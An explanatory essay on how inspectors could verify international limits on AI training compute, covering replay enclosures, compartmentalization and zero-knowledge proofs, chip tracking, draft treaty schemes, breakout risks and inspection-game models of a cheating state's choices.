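The replay computer needs the customer's request, the model's parameters and the code that runs it. Inspectors will not trust the result if the operator controls that computer, but if they control it, the operator will fear that a rival state will copy its most valuable files.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes two physical arrangements. In one, the operator's computer does the work inside an enclosure the inspectors control. In the other, the inspectors' computer does it inside an enclosure the operator controls. The second arrangement gives inspectors the stronger check, because they know exactly what their own computer is running. The less information that can leave the enclosure, the safer this arrangement is for the operator. Ideally, the only output would be a signed statement of whether the replay matched.

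Limits on output protect models much better than they protect ideas or personal data. Suppose the enclosure leaked one kilobit per second. Leaking a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years, so theft of the whole model would not be a serious worry. But a page of text would leak in less than half a minute, and a page can hold a customer's private message or a short description of a training technique that took a company years to develop.

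The replay computer can be slow and simple, since it handles only a small sample. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which proposes similar checks to prevent model theft, suggests running them on ordinary processors with short programs that are easy to audit. It also suggests using several independent replay servers run by separate teams, so that an attacker would have to compromise all of them. Independent servers would also help two states check each other, although each would still want to inspect the other's equipment.

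Engineers have started to test complete systems. Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines network taps and replay on a rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid runs a testbed of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Those attacks should be more informative than the design papers, most of which assume the hardware works as intended.

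### Compartmentalized workloads

Replay on the operator's own computers would avoid exposing secrets, but inspectors could not read the program. They could confirm only what is visible from outside, such as the sizes of the input and output and the amount of computing between them. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) argues that this information is enough to distinguish inference from the training of a leading model.

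The paper calls a workload compartmentalized if it divides into pieces that each have a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computing. Inference naturally has this property. Once the operator has committed to a fixed model and code, each answer should depend only on one customer's request. One of the paper's authors estimates that even a million-token request takes about 2 MB.

Training does not divide this way, because the finished model depends on all of its training data. Reproducing a model trained on a trillion tokens would take about a million times as much input and computing as that long request. A single training step would not pass either, because it starts from the current parameters and other stored values, which are not in the fixed model that the operator declared at the start. All of these values would count as input, and for a large recent model they take up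 10 to 20 TB, or five to ten million times the size of the request.

That gap is wide enough that inspectors could set generous limits for honest users and still prevent anyone from training a leading model. Reuter and colleagues claim that their protocols would work even against training methods invented to defeat them, and without requiring the operator to reveal confidential information. That claim is much stronger than the one Sarbakysh and Moskvin make for network limits, which depend on how people currently train models. If the stronger claim holds up, compartmentalization would be the most attractive basis for an inference-only rule, because it would need neither a trusted foreign computer nor a definition of every possible training program.

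The protocols would still need complete records of the traffic. They might also constrain some legitimate services. A service that stored months of a customer's work, or that used a model adjusted slightly for each user, would depend on information beyond the latest request. The operator would have to declare that information or count it as input, and inspectors would have to decide how much to allow. Like Lucid's design, the proposal targets the largest training runs, so it might not catch a run just above 10^24 FLOP.

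### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to prove that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. An operator could use one to prove that an approved model produced a particular answer while keeping the model's parameters secret, and no foreign computer would have to handle those parameters.

The usual objection to proving a model's outputs is that it takes too much computing. In one small experiment with tiny models, proving that a model had produced a single token took more than a million times as long as producing it. Proving every token would be impractical, but inspectors could ask for proofs after the fact for a random sample. With a millionfold overhead, an operator that set aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs could prove one token in every billion. By the detection formula, if the operator had falsified three billion tokens,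 inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. At four bytes each, three billion tokens are about 12 GB of text, very little compared with the traffic of a training run.

The calculation may be too optimistic. Specialists told one of Plan A's authors that each proof might have to cover every earlier token in the conversation, which for a typical length of 10,000 tokens would require about 10,000 times as much computation. The experimenter replied that a proof could cover one step at a time, but conceded that each step also produces intermediate data, so the amount that could go unchecked would be tens of terabytes instead of gigabytes. That is still only enough for dozens of updates to a trillion-parameter model. The sampling argument probably still holds, but with a far smaller margin than it first appeared to have.

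Researchers are beginning to run larger tests. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides a model's work into chunks and applies sampled proofs to models ranging from GPT-2, released in 2019, to one with 70 billion parameters. The proofs tolerate small rounding differences, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that every calculation within the tolerance gives the same answer. They also acknowledge that the proofs apply to a standardized version of the calculation, so the proofs are not evidence that the data center's chips ran the model at the recorded time. To establish that, inspectors would still need taps and some account of what the chips were doing.

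Proof software can contain errors too. Programmers have sometimes left out a necessary condition, which let false statements pass as proven. Cankaya's working draft therefore proposes starting with replay and moving to proofs if they become practical.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) aim to prove facts about a training run, such as how much computing it used, while adding less than 10% to its cost. They note that earlier proof systems handled only inference or light fine-tuning. Such a proof would not show that an inference-only site is free of training. But if a developer could prove how it made a model at another site, that could support the declared history that Baker and colleagues want for each model.

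### How much computing must inspectors account for?

None of these checks has to be perfect to be useful, but a weak one might hardly slow training at all. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a 2026 analysis that its author wrote for people working on verification, tries to say how good they must be. The author would be confident that checks on inference sites substantially slow training with today's methods only if governments achieved at least one of the following:

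- accounting for more than 95% of the computing or memory at the site
- clearing the memory every few minutes
- replaying outputs so accurately that less than 0.01% of their capacity could carry unexplained information

The 95% figure comes from a comparison with hidden data centers. The author thinks a state might keep about 5% of its computing power in them, so leaving less than 5% unexplained at declared sites would add little to what the state could already use in secret. This is a rough judgment after about a week's work. By the same reasoning, the threshold would have to be stricter for a state with fewer hidden chips.

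Current methods don't meet these thresholds. Even the strictest power check that Kimpson and colleagues analyzed, which has an upper limit of 5.9%, leaves slightly more than 5% unexplained. Amodo's memory wipe takes 43 minutes, about ten times too long to repeat every few minutes, and even a wipe that just fit that interval would leave no time to serve customers.

Accounting for memory may be easier than accounting for computing. When a model generates an answer one token at a time, much of a chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle while the chip waits for data from memory, so even an honest operator of an inference site would struggle to account for 95% of the operations its chips could have performed. But the chips' memory is usually full of model parameters and customers' conversations. Inspectors could replay a sample of requests, measure how much memory they needed and compare the total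 with the memory installed in the machines.

When the analysis first appeared, its author knew of no prototype that met any of the three thresholds and considered it an open question whether governments could install such checks quickly. In a note added later to the same post, after further thought and conversations with others, the author concluded that developing these measures at short notice was feasible and expected prototypes of some of them within a few months. The note describes memory accounting and replay as "probably workable" but does not mention frequent memory clearing.

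## Three draft schemes and the work each gives inspectors

The amount of unexplained computing that inspectors can tolerate at declared data centers depends partly on how many chips the state could have hidden elsewhere. Anyone designing an agreement must therefore divide effort between inspecting known sites and looking for unknown ones. The framework by Baker and colleagues covers both tasks and leaves the limit to negotiators. MIRI's draft allows little training and calls for tracking nearly every AI chip in the world. Plan A allows a large and growing stock of chips, as long as foreign auditors can monitor it.

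### Four checks on a declaration

Baker and colleagues' framework would require operators to report the large clusters they own and what they used them for. It has a separate check for each of four ways an operator could try to evade the limit: describing a job falsely, describing a prohibited job accurately and hoping that nobody notices, leaving a job out of its records, or failing to report a whole cluster.

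| What inspectors need to confirm | Main technical measures |
|---|---|
| The operator did the work it reported | Replay; taps on network traffic; signed activity logs from the chips |
| The reported work was permitted | Tests of the reported models, data and code on computers that both sides trust |
| The records of a declared data center leave out no large job | Compute accounting with power sensors; network taps; chip logs |
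| The declarations leave out no large cluster | Tracking chips from factory to destruction; chips or servers that stop working without approval |

A state that diverts a declared data center could disguise the training as a lawful job or keep it out of the records, so inspectors need both the first and third checks to catch it. Only the fourth check applies to a hidden data center. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies could help with all four.

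A cheater has to defeat only one of these checks, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest check. This doesn't hold if a state commits small violations in several places at once. Baker and colleagues suggest a margin for this. If 10,000 chips would make a serious violation, inspectors might try to detect 5,000 chips in hidden data centers and 5,000 diverted chips in declared ones.

Most of the technology is not ready. Chips could keep the most exact records of their own work, but the security features that would protect those records have often failed. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in such features on its own and AMD's products. Fixing a hardware flaw may mean replacing the chip. Nvidia shipped roughly four million data center chips in 2023, and replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Attaching separate devices to existing chips would avoid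 much of that expense. However, a tap that captured all the traffic between chips would require changes to proprietary hardware, and a smaller training run could go undetected within the margin of error of power sensors.

Programs that encourage staff to report violations could start much sooner. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini names 1,254, and any of them might report a violation. But a government could restrict a secret project to a small, well-vetted group, and the project may need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the programming.

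This framework uses satellite images and visits to suspicious buildings only as supplements, because a state could build a data center underground or inside what looks like another kind of facility. They still have some indirect value, because a state that put a data center underwater to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and the company's staff could reveal it.

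The framework is for "large-scale" computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of AI chips working for several months. Under the assumptions used for MIRI's draft, 5,000 H100s would complete about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, roughly twenty times the draft's limit. A system that reliably caught training runs of that size could still miss many smaller runs that the draft forbids.

### Counting chips before searching for buildings

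Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centers, but they expect monitoring chips to be more reliable. One reason is that developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many sites, so a cheater may not need any single building large enough to attract attention. Even a large secret data center might be hard to detect. Chips, however, come from very few factories, and their purpose is closer to the activity the agreement limits. Baker and colleagues add that governments could hardly track electricity or algorithms instead, since electricity has many other uses and an algorithm takes up almost no space.

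To track chips, inspectors first find each one, either at its present location or as it leaves the factory, and then make sure they don't lose it. They could do this now by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras. In the future, inspectors might locate a chip by having it exchange signals with servers around the world. Because signals take time to travel, a quick reply would show that the chip was near the server. The weak point is the secret key used to verify the chip's identity. If a state extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place.

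The draft by Scher and colleagues sets detailed rules for this bookkeeping. Each government would submit a register of its clusters, with serial numbers where they exist, and update it at least every 90 days. It would announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days in advance and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, so a state could not hide chips by declaring them scrap. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories, including those that make the fast memory used in AI chips. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

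Good records would make it fairly easy to check for missing chips. Suppose factory and sales records show that a state received a million chips, and it has moved 10,000 of them to a hidden data center while still listing them at declared ones. Inspectors choose 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips. By the formula used earlier for replay, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 will be missing. But if an honest operator had mislaid one chip in a thousand, the same test would find at least one missing about 26% of the time, so inspectors would need to follow up a missing chip before calling it a violation.

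Sampling cannot find a chip that appears in no record. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. To find such chips, the draft relies on black-market investigations, informants, power data and satellite images. Inspectors might, for example, visit every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has converted one into a data center.

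Governments would search for the largest clusters first, finding those with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. These deadlines roughly match how long a cluster of each size would take to break the limit. If the chips used a faster 8-bit number format, as Scher and colleagues assume here, 1,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days and 100 in about 117. The smallest covered clusters, with 17 to 100 chips, would take up to two years to find. Under the draft's own text, however, governments would have only 120 days to locate and consolidate everything, which seems optimistic.

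Smaller clusters are also much harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to be able to find clusters of 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Tracking can reveal missing chips even if the state has spread them across sites too small to notice from above.

### Checking the declared sites in MIRI's draft

Inspectors can use tracking to find out where chips are, but learn little from it about what the chips compute. The draft therefore requires continuous on-site verification at declared data centers. Inspectors could install cameras and sensors, replay reported work and limit the connections between chips. If they could not get enough assurance about a group of chips, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

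The low ceiling on training makes part of this job easier, because most declared chips would be allowed to run only existing models, and inspectors could often use the checks for inference-only sites. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve each medium-sized training run (between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP) in writing, after checking that its code used only training methods on an approved list.

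The draft also asks governments to gather scattered chips into fewer places. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. With fewer sites, the same number of inspectors could watch each one more closely. Foreign governments would also find it easier to disable the chips if the state broke the agreement.

Scher and colleagues make an exception for military and intelligence data centers, allowing less physical access and more automated monitoring, since governments would probably refuse to let foreign inspectors look around freely. This may be necessary to get an agreement, but it would give a state an obvious place to divert chips until the automated methods were dependable.

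### How large should the declared stock be?

MIRI's draft and Plan A both leave AI chips in use, but they differ over how much the stock should grow. MIRI's draft lets the governing council limit annual production to what is needed to replace old chips and modestly expand the stock for approved uses. Plan A lets the declared stock grow, partly so that any hidden stock matters less by comparison.

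The table illustrates the trade-off for a state with 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents, the number in Plan A's scenario. The three sizes of its declared stock are hypothetical. The last column is based on the assumptions that the state uses all its declared chips in a breakout, each runs at half its rated speed, and they work together perfectly.

| Declared stock (H100-equivalents) | Hidden chips compared with declared stock | Chips gained by diverting 1% of declared stock | Time to reach 10^28 FLOP in a breakout |
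|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% | 10,000 | 7.7 months |
| 10 million | 5% | 100,000 | 23 days |
| 100 million | 0.5% | 1 million | 2.3 days |

When the declared stock is small, hidden chips matter a great deal, and inspectors have good reason to concentrate on finding them. As the declared stock grows, hidden chips matter less, and small errors at declared sites matter more. If inspectors can account for 99% of a million declared chips, 10,000 remain unaccounted for. With 100 million declared chips, they would have to account for 99.99% to keep the number that low.

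A cheating state with a large stock of chips could also use them for thousands of experiments and for AI systems doing research. This work is much easier to divide among data centers than a single training run. Nobody has shown how to make 100 million chips work efficiently on one run, so the fastest time in the table is unrealistic.

How much these numbers matter depends on what an agreement is meant to prevent. Plan A's hidden program is weak only compared with lawful developers. Scher and colleagues, who think a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. Adding lawful chips would do little to reassure them, since 500,000 hidden chips can perform the same computation however many others exist. Someone mainly worried about one country gaining a military lead could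 reasonably find the relative figure more reassuring.

Growth could also improve inspections. If engineers developed reliable monitoring features, a rapidly growing stock of chips would soon consist largely of new ones that had them. A state whose production was capped would replace its older chips more slowly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that making such features able to resist competent governments would take two to five years, so this advantage would probably not be available at the start.

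### Idle chips and the threat of breakout

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, objected that if Plan A left a lot of computing capacity idle, a state could break out of the deal by turning that capacity to prohibited research. The switch could be quick because the chips would already have power, cooling and network connections. Even with perfect monitoring, other governments would only find out that the breakout had begun.

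Plan A proposes placing new computers within the other side's reach, so that a state that broke the deal could lose the machines it had added under the deal. This fits Kokotajlo's view that data centers built under a deal should not survive if the deal fails.

Such an arrangement might deter a breakout, but the other side would have to act quickly. Governments could easily spend a few days arguing over whether an alarm was genuine. A state with 100 million chips could do a lot of research in that time and copy the results elsewhere before anyone reached the buildings. The threat would also not cover chips the state owned before the deal. By Plan A's estimates, a single leading company might have had about 15 million H100-equivalents at that point, enough to perform 10^28 FLOP in 16 days if they all worked together efficiently.

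The arrangement might also make hidden data centers more attractive. Iraq hid its enrichment plants mainly because it feared an enemy would bomb declared ones. A government that had to keep its most valuable computers within a rival's reach might want some that the rival could not find, even if it had no immediate plan to break the training limit. In a wider crisis, each side might worry that the other would attack its data centers first.

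Scher and colleagues mention several other ways to make withdrawal harder. The United States and China could install switches that let either one permanently disable the other's chips. They could also build chips that work only while several governments keep renewing a license, or put important data centers in third countries, which could seize or destroy the centers after a violation. The draft requires none of these measures. It does require 12 months' notice of withdrawal, but a state planning a sudden breakout would have no reason to give it.

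A shutdown switch or an expired license could stop a breakout without a missile strike, and probably faster. But it would have to work against a government that had physical control of the chips and plenty of time to examine them. It would also give a rival a means of sabotage. Baker and colleagues discuss proposals to require several parties to approve any shutdown, which would reduce the chance that one government could misuse the switch. This could also delay a justified shutdown, especially if the violating state was one of those parties.

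A smaller stock of chips would reduce the harm from a breakout without any such mechanism, but whatever useful work the additional chips could have done would be lost. Scher and colleagues kept existing chips in their draft to avoid that loss.

### What inspectors would learn

Baker and colleagues regard usage declarations, which report what chips did, as much more sensitive than ownership declarations, which report where chips are, because usage records could include model parameters, private data and training methods that a rival could use directly. Chip locations could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

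Checking for diversion can reveal a developer's secrets, a problem that counting chips mostly avoids. The checks also have to continue for as long as the data center operates. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer planning a medium-sized training run would have to let the agreement's technical staff examine all its code and data under supervision. The staff could also request copies of the model during training. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices from the site, but they could still remember what they had read.

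The draft's information-sharing rules would worry third countries in particular. Its technical body would pass everything it received or produced, unfiltered, to the United States and China so that each could reach its own conclusions. The draft also includes a promise to protect commercial and state secrets, but a French or Korean company might doubt that its secrets would stay protected once its records had gone to two foreign governments, each with its own AI companies.

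A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American website about defense and foreign policy, argued more generally that better assurance exposes more secrets. In replay, for example, a check that reports only whether a sampled job matched its record reveals very little. But if the result is suspicious, inspectors will want to see the code and data that the operator wants to protect.

Baker and colleagues compare several ways to conduct such an investigation. A fixed program on a trusted computer could run agreed tests and report only whether the work passed. This would reveal the least information, but the program's designers would have to anticipate every way of cheating the tests. Human inspectors could follow up on anything odd, but they might learn valuable secrets. AI systems might eventually investigate as flexibly as people, and the parties could erase the systems' memories afterward,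 but nobody knows when such systems would be reliable enough.

An Oxford group led by Ben Harack, which is more hopeful about verification, has considered physically isolating human inspectors who volunteer for the work. They could then examine sensitive material without being able to pass it on, though few people might volunteer if the isolation lasted long. Like the enclosures proposed for replay computers, isolation limits what information can leave rather than what inspectors can see, which avoids at least part of the trade-off.

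Plan A avoids part of the problem of theft by inspectors, because it requires developers to publish their training methods. Model parameters and customers' data would still need protection.

### Looking for hidden sites

Searches for hidden data centers intrude less on ordinary companies because inspectors visit only a few suspicious places, but those places may be extremely sensitive. A state hiding a data center would probably put it on a military base, where it could refuse entry for reasons unrelated to AI.

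Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a formal decision to hold a challenge inspection. In the meantime, officials from other countries could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. If the site held 10,000 H100s in ordinary eight-chip servers, the state would need to remove 1,250 servers unnoticed. Erasing data would be much easier but would not help, because having the chips there would itself be a violation.

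The rules for approving these inspections look weaker. The Executive Council must approve them by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Both the inspected state and the requesting state would also have to accept the inspectors. Scher and colleagues model the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. If the draft adopted that rule, neither of the council's first two members could block an inspection alone, because both would have to vote against it. A refusal under the draft's consensus rule might arouse suspicion, as North Korea's did, but inspectors still couldn't enter the building.

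A country could face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, though the council could change this number. Suppose intelligence agencies had narrowed the search to 100 equally suspicious buildings, one of which contained a hidden data center. Twenty inspections would have a 20% chance of finding it in the first year. In the other 80% of cases, inspectors would have entered 20 buildings, possibly including military ones, and found nothing. Governments would have to accept many such failures if they wanted the searches to be more than symbolic.

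False alarms happen at declared data centers too, but inspectors there can usually replay another job or inspect another sensor before making an accusation. With a suspicious building, they may have to go straight from an ambiguous photograph to a demand for entry. Baker and colleagues suggest raising the pressure gradually. Inspectors could first ask for an explanation, then open a focused investigation. If that did not settle the matter, they could demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown, and governments could impose partial penalties. These steps would be most useful when the suspect site was already declared, because a state cannot shut down a data center that it denies having.

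The search would rely heavily on spies. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to run their own intelligence operations and share findings with the technical body, since neither would want to depend on an international agency for something so important. Baker and colleagues likewise doubt that states would authorize an international agency to spy on them. Smaller members would have to trust the two powers to watch each other. That might work while both powers wanted the agreement to last, but smaller members would have little protection if the two privately decided to ignore each other's violations.

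People are probably the best source of information about hidden sites, but the schemes differ on how far to go in questioning them. Plan A relies on reliable lie detectors. Baker and colleagues agree that better lie detection could strengthen interviews but do not recommend developing it, because governments could abuse it. They prefer regular private contact between employees and inspectors, confidential ways to report violations and perhaps financial rewards. The draft adds an offer of asylum for whistleblowers and their families. These measures should make people more willing to speak, but they may help less at a hidden site, because inspectors would not know to interview its staff.

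## Which route a rational cheater prefers

Inspectors should divide their budget between the two routes based partly on which one a state would choose if it weighed the gains against the risks. Nobody has the data to predict that choice, but a short calculation with invented numbers shows which facts matter most and how easily they change the answer.

### A worked example

Suppose a state wants to train a model with 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues. On either route it can use 100,000 H100-equivalents, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The running time, *T*, is then 0.79 years, or about nine and a half months. Before the run, the state needs a setup time, *D*, to build and equip a hidden site or to free machines in a declared one.

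Other governments may discover the violation at any point in *D* or *T*. The detection rate, *h*, measures how quickly they tend to do so. A rate of 0.15 means a 14% chance of discovery within a year. The average wait before discovery is 1/*h* years, which is easier to picture when the rate is high. If the rate stays constant, the chance of finishing unnoticed is

exp(−*h*(*D* + *T*))

where exp(*x*) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Every input in the example is illustrative.

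If *D* is two years and *h* is 0.15 for the hidden site, the state finishes unnoticed 66% of the time. If *D* is 0.1 years and *h* is 0.3 for diversion, discovery comes twice as fast on average, but the project lasts less than eleven months instead of almost three years, so the state finishes unnoticed 77% of the time. If strong workload verification raised *h* to 5, inspectors would discover diversion after about ten weeks on average, and the state's chance of finishing unnoticed would fall to about 1%. The two routes are equally likely to go unnoticed when the detection rate for diversion is about 0.47.

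The state also cares about what it could win or lose. Let *V* be the value of finishing unnoticed, *P* the penalty if others discover the violation first, *C* the money spent, and *p* the chance of finishing unnoticed. The expected gain is

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*P* − *C*

The table assumes that *V* and *P* are $100 billion each. These figures stand in for things without a market price, such as a military lead or the loss of an ally. The hidden site costs $5 billion, including $3.1 billion for chips at $31,000 each. Diversion costs $1.4 billion in lost rent, at $2 per chip per hour.

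| | Hidden data center | Diversion, weak checks | Diversion, strong checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup time (*D*) | 2 years | 0.1 years | 0.1 years |
| Running time (*T*) | 0.79 years | 0.79 years | 0.79 years |
| Detection rate (*h*) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Chance of finishing unnoticed | 66% | 77% | 1% |
| Expected gain | $27 billion | $52 billion | −$99 billion |

Obeying the agreement has an expected gain of zero, so this state would cheat, and it would choose diversion unless the checks were strong. (The example leaves out the option of breaking out openly.) Money has little effect on the choice, since the lower cost of diversion raises the break-even detection rate only from 0.47 to 0.50.

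### What changes the ranking

The size of the training target matters a lot. The next table changes only the amount of training and keeps the same chips, setup times and detection rates.

| Target | Running time | Hidden site finishes unnoticed | Diversion finishes unnoticed | Detection rate for diversion that makes the routes equally safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 73% | 95% | 1.7 |
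| 10^27 FLOP | 9.5 months | 66% | 77% | 0.47 |
| 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.4 years | 52% | 48% | 0.27 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 7.9 years | 23% | 9% | 0.19 |

A rational cheater prefers diversion for targets below about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP and a hidden site for targets above that. For a small target, most of the hidden site's risk comes from its two years of construction, which diversion avoids. For a large target, the state spends most of its time training, so the hidden site's lower detection rate matters more. With the stakes assumed above, however, neither route is worth trying at the two larger targets. The bigger model would have to be worth more than $100 billion to justify the attempt.

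A large computing target can be spread over several training runs and experiments. A state that wanted three models of 10^27 FLOP each, or one such model plus twice that much computing for experiments, would face the odds in the third row. Diversion therefore suits a state that wants a single result quickly, while a hidden site suits one that plans a long program. Iraq's behavior fits this, since it turned to its declared reactor fuel only when it wanted one bomb quickly.

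The ranking can also reverse if the diverted chips provide too little usable capacity. If the state could divert fewer than about 61,000 chips, training would take long enough to make diversion riskier than the hidden site. The same is true if it diverts all 100,000 chips but they train at less than 61% of the assumed speed. Inspectors could therefore discourage diversion without detecting anything. For example, a network limit that halved the training speed would cut a diverted run's chance of finishing unnoticed from 77% to 60%, below the hidden site's 66%.

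If a higher penalty applies equally to both routes, diversion remains the better option, but cheating eventually stops being attractive by either route. At a penalty of $200 billion, only diversion would still have a positive expected gain, and above about $320 billion neither route would.

Delay may also reduce the value of success. Suppose lawful developers elsewhere keep improving their models, so each year of waiting cuts *V* by 30%. The hidden site then has an expected loss of $15 billion, while diversion still has an expected gain of $31 billion. Under a near-freeze like the one Scher and colleagues propose, a secret model would keep its value for longer, so two years of construction would reduce *V* by less. A strict limit may therefore push a patient cheater toward hidden sites.

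### Cheaters with other starting points

A state that already had a working hidden site when the agreement took effect would have no setup time, would have already paid for its chips, and would finish the run unnoticed 89% of the time. Diversion would match that only if its detection rate were as low as 0.13. Completing even one of the two years of construction beforehand would raise the state's chance to about 76%, about the same as for diversion. The first inventory under an agreement is therefore especially important, because an error in it could leave a cheater with the better route already available.

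If a state without a large commercial fleet could divert only 20,000 chips, the run would take four years, and the state would have a 30% chance of finishing undetected. A hidden site with 100,000 chips would give it a better chance, but a country with few declared chips would probably struggle to obtain that many undeclared ones, particularly if inspectors tracked new production. It might instead rent capacity abroad from an operator it did not control.

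Some governments would value deniability highly, and diversion preserves it better than a hidden site does. If deniability reduced the penalty for diversion to $40 billion while the penalty for a hidden site stayed at $100 billion, the state would prefer diversion until the detection rate for diversion reached about 0.81, instead of 0.50. Good records would remove much of this advantage, because inspectors could replay a suspicious job.

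### Where inspection effort should go

Mathematicians have studied such contests, which they call inspection games, since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on them. An inspector with limited resources tries to deter or catch violations, and the other player decides whether to break the rules, knowing that the inspector cannot check everything. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys their applications, which also include auditing and pollution control.

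The basic condition for deterrence is short. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, writes *d* for what a state gains from an undetected violation, *b* for what it loses from a detected one, and β for the chance that the violation goes undetected. Obeying the rules is the better choice when

β < 1 / (1 + *d*/*b*)

To deter a rational cheater, inspectors have to catch more than half of all violations if the gain and the loss are equal, and more than three-quarters if the gain is three times the loss.

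The worked example follows the same rule once *d* and *b* include the money spent. To make both routes unattractive, inspectors would need a detection rate of about 0.23 for hidden sites (a 21% chance of discovery per year) and 0.76 for diversion (53% per year). The lower rate is enough for hidden sites because construction gives searchers two extra years. Neither route requires near-certain detection, although both required rates would rise if the state valued the model more or feared the penalty less.

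The next table shows what happens when inspectors improve one kind of check and neglect the other.

| Detection rate, hidden site | Detection rate, diversion | Expected gain, hidden site | Expected gain, diversion | The state's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | $27 billion | $52 billion | Diversion |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | $27 billion | $27 billion | Either route |
| 0.15 | 5 | $27 billion | −$99 billion | Hidden site |
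| 0.25 | 0.8 | −$5 billion | −$3 billion | Obey |

Raising the detection rate for diversion from 0.3 to 0.5 nearly halves the state's expected gain from cheating. Raising it further to 5 achieves nothing more, because the state builds a hidden site instead and still expects to gain $27 billion. Moderate checks on both routes deter this state, but excellent checks on only one do not. Inspectors should therefore work where they can most reduce the expected gain from the state's best route, and once the two routes are about equally attractive, they have to improve checks on both together.

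Avenhaus describes a similar pattern in dividing arms control inspections among classes of target. Inspectors have to put more effort into the classes where violations are more profitable, and violations also concentrate there. In his simplest example, Munich's public transport, ticket inspectors should check passengers just often enough that the average fine per ticketless ride equals the fare, so that passengers gain nothing by evading it.

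#### Acquisition path analysis

The IAEA plans its nuclear inspections in a related way. Its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes a method that starts from the whole country. In acquisition path analysis, IAEA staff work out every technically plausible way a state could obtain material for a bomb, divide each path into steps, and set an objective for detecting each step. They then look for several possible checks for each objective and compare their costs. From the late 1980s, before it adopted this method, the IAEA followed lists of checks for each type of plant. The lists didn't give the purpose of each check, so inspectors concentrated on completing them.

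The IAEA gives an objective higher priority if the state has the technical ability to follow the path, if the step involves material close to weapon grade, and if the agency can detect the step effectively. It also considers how many paths the objective covers. A similar analysis for computing would probably give chip tracking a high priority, because almost every version of a hidden data center needs undeclared chips. Replay would cover fewer routes, but it might be the most effective check on those.

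The IAEA's example of a path includes both declared and undeclared facilities. Diverting declared data centers and building hidden ones can also complement each other, so inspectors cannot judge the risks of the two routes separately.

In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues turn this analysis into an inspection game. Experts grade each step from 0 to 3 on difficulty, time and cost, where 0 is the most attractive to the state. A program averages the three grades for each step, adds the averages along each path, and ranks the paths by their totals. The researchers then calculate how a state would choose between complying and taking one of the paths, given the chance of detection on each, and look for the cheapest set of inspections that makes compliance the state's best choice.

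This method keeps paths that look unattractive at first, since a state may turn to one of them when inspectors concentrate on the others. In a 2014 article in the bulletin of ESARDA, a European association for safeguards research, the same group compared two test states with similar nuclear industries, only one of which had accepted the Additional Protocol. They wanted to show how the protocol's wider access affects the chance of detection and where inspectors should concentrate. Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues (2016) applied the approach to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, and *A strategic model for state compliance verification* (2016) extends it to arms control treaties in general.

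The IAEA has used country-wide planning, though not necessarily with these formulas. In 2014 it had tailored inspection plans for 53 states, and according to NTI it finished updating them in 2016.

### Unknown detection rates

The most serious weakness in the worked example is that nobody knows the detection rates. Listner and colleagues call estimating them for hidden facilities an unsolved task, even after decades of nuclear inspections. Inspectors can calculate how likely they are to notice missing uranium at a declared plant, but a hidden plant could be anywhere, and it isn't clear in advance which clue would reveal it. But without some estimate, an inspectorate cannot explain why it divides its budget as it does.

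Of the four suggested ways to estimate how reliably a full search would find hidden plants, the simplest assumes that it would do so as often as full inspections catch violations at declared plants, about 90% of the time. That assumption is almost impossible to test. Another method counts past successes and failures, but few cases are known. A third combines the clues that a hidden plant might produce, which requires a prior guess about how likely the state is to have one.

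The fourth divides intelligence work into planning, collecting, processing, analyzing and reporting, and estimates the chance of an error at each stage. It is probably the most useful for computing, because it shows where a search is weak even if the final number is doubtful. If each of the five stages worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole search would succeed only about 33% of the time.

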